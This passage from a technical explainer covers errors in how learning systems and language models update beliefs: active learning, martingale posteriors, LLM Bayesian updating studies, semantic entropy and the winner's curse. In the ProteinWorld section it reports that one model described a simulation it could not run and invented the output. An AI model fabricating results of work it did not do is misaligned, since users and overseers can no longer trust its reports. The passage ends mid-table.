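Reweighting did worst on the informative images, which change the posterior most and so leave few samples that fit. These are the images that a data-selection system is meant to find. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that the number of parameters is the main obstacle and have not yet tried better posteriors.

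An engineer can avoid the mismatch by also using reweighting for the real update. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) adapts a trained ensemble to a few labelled examples in this way, using one forward pass. A score computed with the same reweighting has no update error, though the system may still learn less than it would from retraining.

Another option is to approximate the training itself. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its parameters θ = (1, 0) fit one example with inputs (1, 0) and label 1. A new example has inputs (1, 1) and label 3. A single gradient step on it, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the parameters to (1.2, 0.2). Training on both examples until the model fits both moves the parameters to (1, 2). For inputs (0, 1), the prediction rises from 0 to 0.2 after the single step and to 2 after full training.

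A *linearised* update goes straight to the end point. It assumes that the network's outputs change in proportion to its weights, which is roughly true for small changes, and solves for the predictions at which training would stop:

new prediction at x = old prediction at x + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (labels − old predictions at X).

Here X is the training set including the new example, and K, the *neural tangent kernel*, measures how far a training step on one example moves the prediction for another. The formula gives exactly 2 in the two-parameter model but is an approximation in a real network.

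| Assumed update | Computation per imagined label | Main reason it differs from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | Trivial for simple models, infeasible for most networks | Gradient descent does not follow Bayes' rule |
| Reweighting | One multiplication per ensemble member | No member may fit the new data |
| Single gradient step | One backward pass | Training takes many steps |
| Linearised training | One addition to a stored matrix calculation | The kernel changes as the network learns |
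| Full retraining | Many passes through the data | Each run has a different random seed |

*Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) used the linearised update to choose the images whose labels would most change a network's predictions. On handwritten digits, this method was more than 100 times faster than retraining the network for each candidate image. Two other versions, one using a single gradient step and one based on infinitely wide networks, did no better than random choice.

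The linearised version also selected better data than the retraining it was meant to imitate. Mohamadi and colleagues explain that training a network to convergence for every candidate is hard, and they allowed only 15 passes through the data. The comparison therefore shows that the linearised score is useful, but not how closely it matches retraining to convergence. Their score also uses only the most likely label for each image instead of averaging over all labels, so it changes the proxy as well as the update.

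### Random seeds

Two training runs on the same data produce different networks because they start from different random weights. The true expected uncertainty reduction averages over these starting weights as well as over the data.

Even full retraining gives a noisy estimate of how a new label will change a model, because the result also depends on the random seed. Suppose one more label lowers a network's average uncertainty by 0.001, while changing the seed shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.01. Retraining 100 times for each of 1,000 candidates would still leave a standard error of 0.001 in each candidate's average, which is as large as the gain. If all the candidates were equally useful, the one that looked best would appear to give about four times its real gain. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a proper look-ahead should use several training runs, perhaps with different learning-rate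 schedules.

The actual update also depends on whether engineers continue training the old network or retrain from scratch. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that both methods give the same predictions in the limit of infinite width, but the proof does not cover networks of ordinary size.

### An update rule is a joint prediction

Every rule for updating beliefs implies probabilities for several outcomes together. By the chain rule of probability,

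P(first, second) = P(first) × P(second, after updating on the first).

Conversely, a system that can predict outcomes jointly can update on the first by division, without any retraining.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate the difference between single and joint predictions with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both.

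| Belief about the coin | P(heads) | P(two heads) | P(heads) after one head | Value of the first toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit |

The value of the first toss is the expected reduction in the entropy of the second. This is zero for the fair coin, because the first toss does not make the second any less uncertain, and one bit for the other coin, because the first toss determines the second. Testing single predictions cannot distinguish the two beliefs about the coin, even though these beliefs imply opposite decisions about whether to toss.

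Joint predictions also determine how informative a batch is. For the coin with two heads or two tails, scoring two tosses separately gives a total of two bits, but together they provide only one because the second repeats the first. The correct batch score is the joint entropy of all the labels minus the entropy that would remain if the parameters were known. Kirsch and colleagues suggest testing methods on pools that contain duplicates, where a method with poor joint predictions will keep choosing copies of the same example.

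*Retention-constrained fine-tuning of a pre-trained aluminium MACE potential for non-equilibrium defect dynamics* (2026) adapts a neural network that predicts the energies and forces in aluminium. Each label requires a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation, so the system selects atomic configurations in batches. The selection score treats only 144 weights in the network's linear output layers as uncertain. In such a model, the remaining uncertainty depends on which configurations the system selects and not on their labels, so the system can update it exactly after each selection and avoid near-duplicates. Between rounds, however, gradient training changes all the network's parameters, so the update is exact only for a much smaller model than the one being trained.

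### Why good single predictions are not enough

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) prove in *From Predictions to Decisions* that a system needs joint information to learn step by step, even if users score only its single predictions. Suppose the system keeps its current parameters but not its old data. If its total excess loss on all remaining single predictions is at most ε, its parameters must contain all but at most ε of the information in the old data about future outcomes taken together. If the system stored only "0.5" for one of the two coins, that number would not determine whether its prediction should stay at 0.5 after a head or jump to 1.

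They also describe a gambler with K actions, of which K − 1 pay out with a known probability of one half. The last action pays either every time or never, with equal probability. Over 100 rounds, a gambler who tries the last action first and repeats it only if it pays expects 74.75 payouts, while one who never tries it expects 50. The single predictions are 0.5 for every action, so they give no reason to try the last one.

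Accurate joint predictions are also sufficient for good decisions, in the following sense. Thompson sampling is a method that draws one plausible version of the world from the system's beliefs and takes the best action in it. For a variant of this method, Wen and colleagues prove that the expected total shortfall over T rounds, compared with always taking the best action, is at most

√(½ K T log K) + ( K/√(2τ) + √(2ε) ) T,

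where τ is the number of future rounds predicted jointly and ε is the Kullback–Leibler error of those predictions. The guarantee is demanding. With ten actions, reducing each term in the brackets to 0.1 per round takes an ε of 0.005 and joint predictions over 5,000 rounds. As an upper bound, it does not imply that real systems need such accuracy.

The experimental evidence comes from the Neural Testbed, in which Osband and colleagues used random neural networks to generate two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs, so they knew the true probabilities. They trained several methods on up to 1,000 examples and measured the Kullback–Leibler error of predictions for one input and for ten inputs jointly.

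| Method | Error, one prediction | Error, ten joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Factorised variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin sampler | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The first five methods perform almost equally well on single predictions. A single network treats the ten outcomes as independent, so its error on all ten together is roughly ten times its error on one. Ordinary ensembles and dropout do little better. The better ensemble adds a fixed random function to each member, which keeps the members' predictions different where data are scarce.

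Osband and colleagues then had every method except the slow Langevin sampler choose among 1,000 actions over 50,000 rounds. The methods' losses correlated strongly with joint error but not significantly with single-prediction error. The test problems are artificial and resemble the networks under test, but the result held when the researchers varied the size and activation function of the networks that generated the data.

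Kirsch and colleagues discuss an objection by Wang and colleagues, who found that joint scores on ordinary datasets add little to single-prediction scores. This happens because randomly chosen images from a curated collection are mostly unrelated, so learning one label hardly changes the prediction for the next. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) avoids this problem with *dyadic sampling*, which picks two inputs at random and draws many labels for that pair. Under dyadic sampling, the differences between methods on the Neural Testbed also appeared on real datasets. Kirsch and colleagues reply that this tests updating on only two points at a time, and that actively chosen data are a harder and more realistic test.

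*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) supports the case for testing the update directly. This benchmark compares Bayesian methods for adapting multimodal language models with small sets of extra weights. When the methods chose their own training data, they ranked differently than in earlier evaluations, and every Bayesian method except the Laplace approximation had better log loss than the non-Bayesian methods. But the Bayesian methods selected data by BALD and the non-Bayesian methods by entropy, so part of the advantage may come from the selection score.

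### Martingale posteriors

If an update rule implies a joint prediction of all future data, it also implies uncertainty about parameters. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, build a method on this idea. They treat a parameter as something anyone could calculate exactly from unlimited data, so uncertainty about it is uncertainty about the data still missing. Their procedure, *predictive resampling*, needs a predictive model and an update rule but no prior or likelihood:

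1. Draw an observation from the current predictive model.
2. Update the model as if the observation were real.
3. Repeat many times, then calculate the parameter from the real and simulated data together.
4. Return to the real data and start again. The spread of the results is the *martingale posterior*.

Simulating future observations from the model's own predictions and updating on each one by Bayes' rule reproduces the ordinary posterior. In one example, observations have variance 1, the prior for their mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are ten real observations. The exact posterior variance of the mean is 1/11. When the model has N observations, the next simulated one changes the estimated mean by a random amount with variance 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). From N = 10 onwards, these variances sum to exactly 1/11. Stopping after 1,000 simulated observations gives 1/11 − 1/1011,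 which is about 1 per cent too small.

Other update rules are allowed if they meet two conditions. The sequence of predictive models must settle down to a limit, and the average of that limit must equal the current predictive model. Fong and colleagues guarantee both with the *martingale condition*:

average of the next predictive model, over observations drawn from the current one = the current predictive model.

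Simulated data contain no new information, so on average they should not move beliefs in any direction. Suppose nine of ten real tosses of a coin were heads. After each simulated toss, a rule updates the probability of heads as Bayes' rule does, then moves it 1 per cent of the way towards one half as a crude form of regularisation. After 1,000 simulated tosses, nearly every run ends within about 0.01 of one half, so the resulting posterior puts almost all its probability on a nearly fair coin, despite the real tosses.

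The martingale condition prevents such drift but does not ensure sensible uncertainty. After nine heads in ten tosses, Bayes' rule moves the prediction of 0.83 by 1/13 of its distance to the next outcome, then by 1/14, 1/15 and so on. A learner with a fixed learning rate might move its prediction by 1/13 of the distance every time. Both rules satisfy the condition and give the same joint probabilities for the next two tosses. The table shows how much predictive variance falls under each rule when future data are simulated from the rule's own predictions.

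| Simulated tosses | Bayes' rule | Fixed step of 1/13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.0049 | 0.0080 |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.0622 |
| Unlimited | 0.0107 | 0.1389 |

The fixed-step rule's prediction stops changing only when it reaches 0 or 1. The rule's martingale posterior therefore assigns probability 0.83 to the coin having two heads and 0.17 to it having two tails. A check on one or two tosses would never reveal this problem.

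As *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes, a martingale posterior has the same ingredients as an estimated uncertainty reduction, so it is subject to the same errors. The starting predictive model serves as the proxy for the data-generating process. Averaged over the simulated futures, the updated predictions equal the starting ones, so predictive resampling cannot correct a mistake in the starting model. The update rule controls how far the simulated futures spread, and stopping the simulation early removes part of that spread. Fong and colleagues leave misspecification in their framework as an open question.

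The simplest version uses the observed records as the proxy. Each step draws one record at random and adds a copy to the pool, which reproduces the Bayesian bootstrap. For the ten tosses, it gives a Beta(9, 1) posterior with a mean of 0.9. If all ten tosses had been heads, the posterior would put all its probability on the coin always landing heads, because tails could never enter the pool.

Recent work uses the framework when priors are awkward to choose or a good predictor already exists. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) applies it to grouping data, and *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) applies it to data that consist of directions.

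Tabular foundation models suit this task because they can update without retraining. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025), these networks predict labels but don't give uncertainty for quantities such as an average or a quantile. Martingale posteriors can supply that uncertainty. *TabMGP* (2025) uses one such network, TabPFN, as both the predictive model and the update rule.

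*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that training pushes TabPFN towards the exact posterior predictions for the artificial datasets it learned from, so its uncertainty estimates depend on how those datasets were designed. A real table unlike them introduces proxy error. Update error can also arise, because the trained network is only approximately Bayesian and isn't guaranteed to satisfy the martingale condition exactly. A bias too small to notice in one predicted row could build up over the hundreds of simulated rows that predictive resampling may need.

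## Language models that simulate data and update their own beliefs

Like TabPFN, a large language model can generate imagined data, as text, and take them in without retraining. It is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. If a system is choosing which question to ask a patient, the model can serve as the proxy for the data-generating process by generating replies the patient might give. Adding the real reply to the text changes the model's probabilities for everything that follows, so the same network also performs the update.

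*In-context updating* means changing a model's predictions by adding information to its input text, called the context, while its parameters stay fixed. It takes one pass through the network instead of a training run, so a designer can apply the real update to every imagined reply, which would bring the update error to zero. But in-context updating may be a poor way to learn, and using one model both to simulate data and to update on it creates a difficulty that does not arise in the coin example.

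### Why the order of sampling matters

For the coin, drawing a bias and then a toss gives the same joint probabilities as drawing a toss and then a bias, because the probabilities obey Bayes' rule. A language model produces each probability in response to a different prompt, so the probabilities may be inconsistent with each other.

Suppose a hidden animal is either a cat or a dog, and the candidate question is "Does it purr?" The model gives the two animals equal probability. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a cat and 0.1 for a dog. When the context doesn't name the animal, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.3. It gives cat a probability of 0.6 after a "yes" and 0.3 after a "no".

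| Quantity | Animal first, then answer | Answer first, then animal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a cat after "yes" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a cat after "no" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a cat before any answer | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.06 bits |

The same model therefore rates the question as either very useful or nearly worthless. When the answer comes first, even the current belief about the animal depends on which question the system is evaluating, because the 0.39 is an average over that question's answers.

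Choudhury and colleagues link the order in which the hypothesis and answer are drawn to a choice of proxy and update. Drawing the hypothesis first uses the model's answers, averaged over hypotheses, as the proxy and assumes the system will update by Bayes' rule. Drawing the answer first uses the model's direct prediction of the answer as the proxy and assumes in-context updating. They advise designers to consider which assumed update is closer to the system's actual update.

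They put more weight on the practical matter of which entropy the system has to measure. If the system draws the hypothesis first, it measures the entropy of answers, which is easy when the only answers are "yes" and "no". If it draws the answer first, it measures the entropy of hypotheses, which may be free text. When the hypothesis is the program a user wants, for example, many different programs do the same job, so the entropy of the text can be high even when it is clear what the user wants. Drawing the answer first makes more sense when answers are complex and hypotheses simple.

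### BED-LLM step by step

Choudhury and colleagues built BED-LLM around the hypothesis-first order. Their main test is the game 20 Questions, in which a player must identify a hidden thing by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. In each turn, an ordinary program calls the language model for small tasks and does the probability calculations itself:

1. **Generate hypotheses.** The model lists a varied batch of candidates that fit the answers so far. The program also keeps candidates that survived the previous turn.
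2. **Filter them.** For each candidate, the model gives the probability of every answer already received. The program discards a candidate if any of these probabilities is too low, removes duplicates and gives the survivors equal weight.
3. **Propose questions.** The model writes a varied set of possible questions.
4. **Estimate the information gain.** The program computes each question's BALD score with hypotheses in place of parameters, which is the entropy of the average answer minus the average entropy for individual candidates.
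5. **Ask.** The program asks the question with the highest score and adds the real answer to the history.

In the paper's example, the hidden target is a famous person. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because the candidates split evenly between yes and no, and the answer for each one is clear. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. The answer to this question is almost as uncertain, but it would stay uncertain even if the system knew who the person was.

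BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with prompting the model directly for its next question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, one of six models tested, as the percentage of 100 hidden targets identified by the end of the game. The last three rows are versions of BED-LLM with one part changed in each.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
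| Direct prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Direct prompting with written reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM, plain in-context beliefs | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM, answer-first order | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| BED-LLM, entropy only | 88 | 64 | 49 |

Plain in-context updating, without the filter, reduced performance the most on all three sets. Choudhury and colleagues found two faults in it that worsened as the history grew. First, the model's beliefs could contradict the history. For example, GPT-4o-mini's candidates included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after an earlier answer had established that the person was male. Second, beliefs could narrow too early. In one example, 200 independent draws after two questions produced mostly a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh, although many other people fitted the answers.

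The gain was this large partly because the test was favourable. A second language model answered the questions, and in some runs it was a copy of the model asking them. In those runs, the proxy's answer probabilities for a given target were the real ones, so proxy error could come only from the list of hypotheses. The advantage persisted when a different model answered. In a harder task, inferring the film tastes of 200 simulated users from five questions, BED-LLM improved recommendations by less.

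BED-LLM's score also has some update error. It assumes that the model updates by applying Bayes' rule to the current candidates, which can only reweight them, but the real update also adds new ones. If an answer cuts ten candidates to five, that counts as a one-bit gain in the score. If the model then adds five new candidates that fit the answer, the entropy returns to its starting value.

### How close current models come to Bayes' rule

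BED-LLM's tests used models that are now old, and Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked whether newer ones still need the help. They compared language models with an *oracle*, a program that applies Bayes' rule, in two settings with 40 runs each:

- In 20 Questions, the hidden targets were 40 animals. The oracle took its likelihoods from the tested model's own answers, so the comparison measured whether the model's beliefs were consistent with each other. A model could do well here and still be wrong about animals.
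- In ProteinWorld, the model had to identify a protein from up to six experiments. The researchers generated five fictional worlds, each with eight protein classes, and made every class the hidden truth once. The prompt contained the prior and all the probability rules, so there was one correct posterior, and memorised facts could not help.

In each setting, one oracle received exactly the evidence the model had collected, so any difference between the oracle's beliefs and the model's was update error. Comparison with a second oracle, which chose its own experiments, showed how much worse the final result was because of the model's updates.

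The tested models were Qwen2.5-32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4 (31B and 26B) and Qwen3.6-35B. When they answered without first writing out any reasoning, all five diverged from the oracle after a few experiments. By the end, they put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true answer than the oracle that chose its own experiments. Filbry and colleagues describe this as a loss of at least 30 per cent in final success. In 20 Questions, the weaker models' final accuracy fell close to zero.

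In an example with four proteins, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning was too uncertain after the first experiment. The prior was uniform, and the experiment gave a reading of −1.47. The probability density of that reading is 0.354 under the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 under Nebulase and practically zero under the other two, so the exact posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. The model gave 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly, but the entropy of its beliefs was 0.65 instead of 0.15, so a system relying on it would have overestimated how much remained to be learned.

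With reasoning switched on, the same model gave the exact posterior. Reasoning closed most of the gap for all three models that support it. On the simpler version of ProteinWorld, their beliefs were almost identical to the oracle's, and Gemma 4 31B matched the oracle's success throughout. In 20 Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors on ProteinWorld were arithmetic slips or answers cut off before the calculation finished. The models often wrote thousands of words rechecking a posterior that was already correct.

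In the harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihood is an integral that has no closed-form solution. Filbry and colleagues tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version, with and without the ability to run Python code. The table shows the model's beliefs, in per cent, in an example with four proteins and two experimental results.

| Source of the beliefs | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
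|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 36.0 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 26.1 |
| Gemini with reasoning and code | 37.2 | 21.4 | 14.8 | 26.6 |
| Gemini with reasoning only | 10.2 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemini with reasoning, instructed not to simulate | 54.6 | 45.4 | 0 | 0 |

Without code, Gemini correctly recognized that the integral was intractable and proposed random simulation. It then described a simulation it could not run and made up the results. When the prompt ruled out simulation, it approximated too crudely and gave two proteins a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise under Bayes' rule. With code, it wrote a correct simulation, and it matched the oracle across the experiments.

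Not every model invented the output. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation. Stronger models than these now exist, so the failures may already be out of date. The successes depend less on the choice of model, but they come from a task in which the prompt gives the true probabilities. In other tasks, the model has to supply its own probabilities.

### When the model supplies its own probabilities

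*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far several ways of getting language models to take in evidence depart from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others followed a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often gave better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities do not describe the world accurately.

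As with the half-weight shortcut for the coin, an update error can offset an error in the model. Suppose a model assumes that a positive test is ten times as probable in ill patients as in healthy ones, when the real ratio is three. Starting from even odds, exact updating with the model's ratio gives a 91 per cent probability of illness, while the correct value is 75 per cent. A rule of thumb that halves the weight of the evidence, by taking the square root of the ratio, gives 76 per cent. In ProteinWorld the likelihoods are correct, so there is no model error to offset, and exact updating is the best available method on average.

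Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games with hidden information. In one game, the model played many rounds against an opponent of one of two types. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's belief about the opponent from its internal activity, and compared each change in that belief with the change given by Bayes' rule. For example, if one type plays action A 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type.

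They scored the match with a correlation introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which reports that larger and more capable models update more coherently. The correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game, and by turn 3 in a poker game and a word game with a hidden player. In the repeated game, Llama's updates were about the right size early on and too small later. The main games required an immediate choice without written reasoning, so the results fit those of Filbry and colleagues for models with reasoning off, but they don't show whether reasoning would prevent the decline.

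In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, models with reasoning overreacted. Five frontier models chose batches of experiments on seven published datasets, covering problems such as protein engineering and catalyst design. A separate language model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each option of being part of the best candidate. These beliefs broke the martingale condition, because their current values partly predicted how they would change. High estimates tended to fall and low ones to rise, as happens when new data get too much weight. The overreaction appeared in every model, on every dataset and at every step, and beliefs changed most after the first batch.

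Measurement noise can also look like overreaction, because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be lower next time. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true beliefs, a perfect Bayesian will appear to reverse 20 per cent of any deviation from the average at each step. Akke and colleagues corrected for this, and the overreaction remained.

The two studies disagree on whether models update too much or too little, but they used different tasks and measured beliefs differently. In both, updates were larger relative to Bayes' rule early on than later. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had a model generate a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question and found that its beliefs drifted in the early stages, even though generating the answers gave it no new information.

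### Is external belief-tracking still needed?

Filbry and colleagues reimplemented BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt on the three newer models that support reasoning. The prompt told the model to list up to ten possible animals, think of up to ten questions, estimate the information gain of each and ask the best one. The prompt matched BED-LLM over the course of the game and sometimes did better. By contrast, BED-LLM had previously beaten written reasoning by 31 points for GPT-4o on animals.

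This is good evidence that a game with a familiar subject and clear answers no longer needs a separate program to do the updating. It doesn't show that BED-LLM's method is unnecessary, since the prompt spells out a simplified version of it. The evidence is also weaker for choosing data than for interpreting them. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that reasoning greatly improved inference but only modestly improved decisions about what to sample. In the biochemical tests, the models' written reasoning included plans to explore, yet they kept choosing candidates close to those already in the context. Giving them a statistical tool that reported uncertainty helped only partly.

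A stored record of beliefs can also help a model keep its probabilities consistent across conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite. In separate conversations, almost every model broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35 per cent probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88 per cent probability that it would not. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini's violations fell to 10 per cent and Gemma's to one scenario in 30. Filbry and colleagues recommend that a system working across many conversations keep an explicit record of its probabilities, both for consistency and so that people can inspect it.

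The most sensible approach is for the language model to propose hypotheses and build the probability model, with the arithmetic run as code and the result stored outside the conversation. Code applies Bayes' rule to eight proteins almost instantly, without thousands of words of checking. This approach doesn't correct a wrong likelihood, and given the results of Chen and colleagues, designers should test whether exact updating helps on their task before imposing it.

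### Uncertainty scores built from a model's own samples

Many systems measure how much a model's answers vary instead of using explicit hypotheses. The best-known such score is *semantic entropy*. The system samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the group frequencies. If ten answers all name Paris in different words, the entropy is 2.30 nats when each wording counts separately and zero when the answers are grouped by meaning. If seven answers name Paris, two Lyon and one Nice, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats.

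Answers can also vary because the question is unclear. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) generates several clarified versions of a question and splits the total uncertainty into three parts: specification uncertainty, which clarifying the question would remove; epistemic uncertainty; and the aleatoric uncertainty that would remain after clarification. If "Who won the race?" could refer to either of two races, each with a known winner, all the uncertainty is about specification, and the system should ask which race the user means.

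The test used 1,971 questions from a dataset of ambiguous and clear questions. With two small Gemma models, ordinary semantic entropy scored an ambiguous question higher than a clear one 50 and 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Specification uncertainty did so 66 and 67 per cent of the time. The calculation treats samples from the model as if they came from the real process, so the parts of the uncertainty it reports are estimates with proxy error.

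Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, estimate how often a model will give an answer that is improbable under the true rule for a task. The context contains a few solved examples, such as news stories labelled by topic, and the method works like predictive resampling:

1. The model generates many further examples and labels, each conditioned on those before it.
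2. The model answers the real question using only the original examples.
3. The method checks whether that answer is improbable once the imagined examples are in the context.
4. It repeats the process and reports the share of answers that fail the check.

If the original examples leave the task unclear, different runs generate examples of different tasks, and many answers fail the check. Jesson and colleagues report accurate estimates of the real error rate for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models. The approximations they list include using a finite number of generated examples and using the model's predictions in place of the true ones. If the model consistently misinterprets the labels, its generated examples will repeat the error, and its wrong answers will pass the check.

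Every score in this family has this limit, because each score depends only on the probabilities the model gives to its answers. Suppose a model gives one date 95 per cent of the time for each of two historical questions, and only one of the two dates is right. The semantic entropy is 0.20 for both questions. For either question, ten samples will all agree about 60 per cent of the time, and a thousand samples will only measure the 95 per cent more precisely.

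Agreement among people is persuasive because their errors are often independent. If ten independent witnesses are each right 70 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no question with even odds, and all ten agree, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. But if a model repeats one stored belief in all ten samples, and such beliefs are right 70 per cent of the time, the odds are still 7 to 3, the same as after one sample. Agreement between samples can therefore be weak evidence, as in the van Gogh example, where the samples clustered on a few names although the evidence left many others possible.

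Checking related facts can help reveal an isolated error. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) judges a model's belief by its answers about both the fact itself and related facts. For example, a wrong birth date may conflict with the person's graduation date. But a model that has learned a consistent false account will also pass this test.

Comparing different models can catch errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. In the biochemical tests, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 both consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal in a catalyst) in one dataset, with and without reasoning or tools, over 750 selections in total. Their agreement would have been misleading evidence against the best ligand.

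## How these errors affect automated choices

A system that acts on its estimates usually picks the option with the highest estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so the system also tends to pick options whose estimates are much too high.

### Why choosing magnifies error

Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and a system estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. The highest averages 2.5 with 100 options and 3.2 with 1,000. This overestimate is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

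The overstatement is smaller when the options really differ. For the best of N options, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives its average size as

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N,

where V is the variance of the estimation error, λ is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences, and m_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, λ is one half. The best of ten estimates then averages 2.18, of which 1.09 is error. Choosing still pays, because a random pick would be worth 0 on average, but the chosen option delivers only half of what its estimate promised.

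The overstatement matters less when the task is only to pick one of several treatments. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the uncorrected estimates should do well there. It matters more when a system uses the estimate to decide whether to act at all. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers loops in which a language model proposes changes and keeps those that test best. Suppose a change makes the system worse by e, and the test's noise has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement 16 per cent of the time, and the measured gain will then average about 0.5e.

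Options with noisier estimates are also chosen too often. If nine of the ten worthless options have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the tenth has errors with a standard deviation of 1, the tenth will have the highest estimate about 44 per cent of the time.

The same thing happens when the estimates are measures of uncertainty. Suppose ten options all have a true uncertainty of 1, which a system estimates with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the system picks the option with the highest estimate, as in active learning, that estimate will be 1.31 on average. If it picks the option with the lowest estimate to avoid uncertainty, that estimate will be 0.69 on average, about 30 per cent below the true value.

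An ordinary accuracy test may miss the errors that determine an automated system's choices. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, past treatments were random, and the analyst splits the data into separate samples, yet none of the predicted gain is real because the model is misspecified where there is little data. For example, suppose every dose of a drug has an effect of 0, and a model predicts this correctly for 99 per cent of past doses but predicts an effect of 1 for the rest. Its average squared error is only 0.01, but anyone who uses it to find the best dose will choose one whose effect it predicts wrongly.

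### Regret and Thompson sampling

Choices also determine what a system learns next. In the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a system picks one of several options, called arms, in each round and receives a random reward. It learns about the arm it picked and gets no reward data from the others. *Regret* is the reward it loses by not always picking the best arm:

regret after T rounds = T × (average reward of the best arm) − expected total reward of the arms picked.

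Every learner has some regret, so what matters is how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret grows in proportion to √T, a hundred times as many rounds bring ten times the regret, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whereas if it grows linearly with T, the average stays the same.

In each round, Thompson sampling acts on one random draw from the posterior. It picks promising arms often and uncertain ones occasionally, so it gathers data about both. With the exact posterior and standard assumptions, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T.

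*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) uses a decomposition that shows where the exact posterior matters. The loss in a round is the sum of two differences:

- the best arm's real value minus the drawn value of the chosen arm;
- the drawn value of the chosen arm minus its real value.

With the exact posterior, the first difference averages zero over the system's beliefs, but with an approximate posterior it may not. The second difference is a form of winner's curse, and it shrinks as the system collects data on the arms it picks.

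### Posteriors that are too wide or too narrow

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke give an example with two arms in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019). Rewards average 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior wrongly favours arm 2, with means of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. They compared exact Thompson sampling with two approximations that keep the posterior's centre but multiply its standard deviations by 4.5 or by 0.3. The table shows the probability of picking an arm at three points, calculated from these numbers.

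| Posterior used | Picks arm 1 in the first round | Picks arm 1 after learning only arm 2's average | Picks arm 2 after 50 typical rewards from each |
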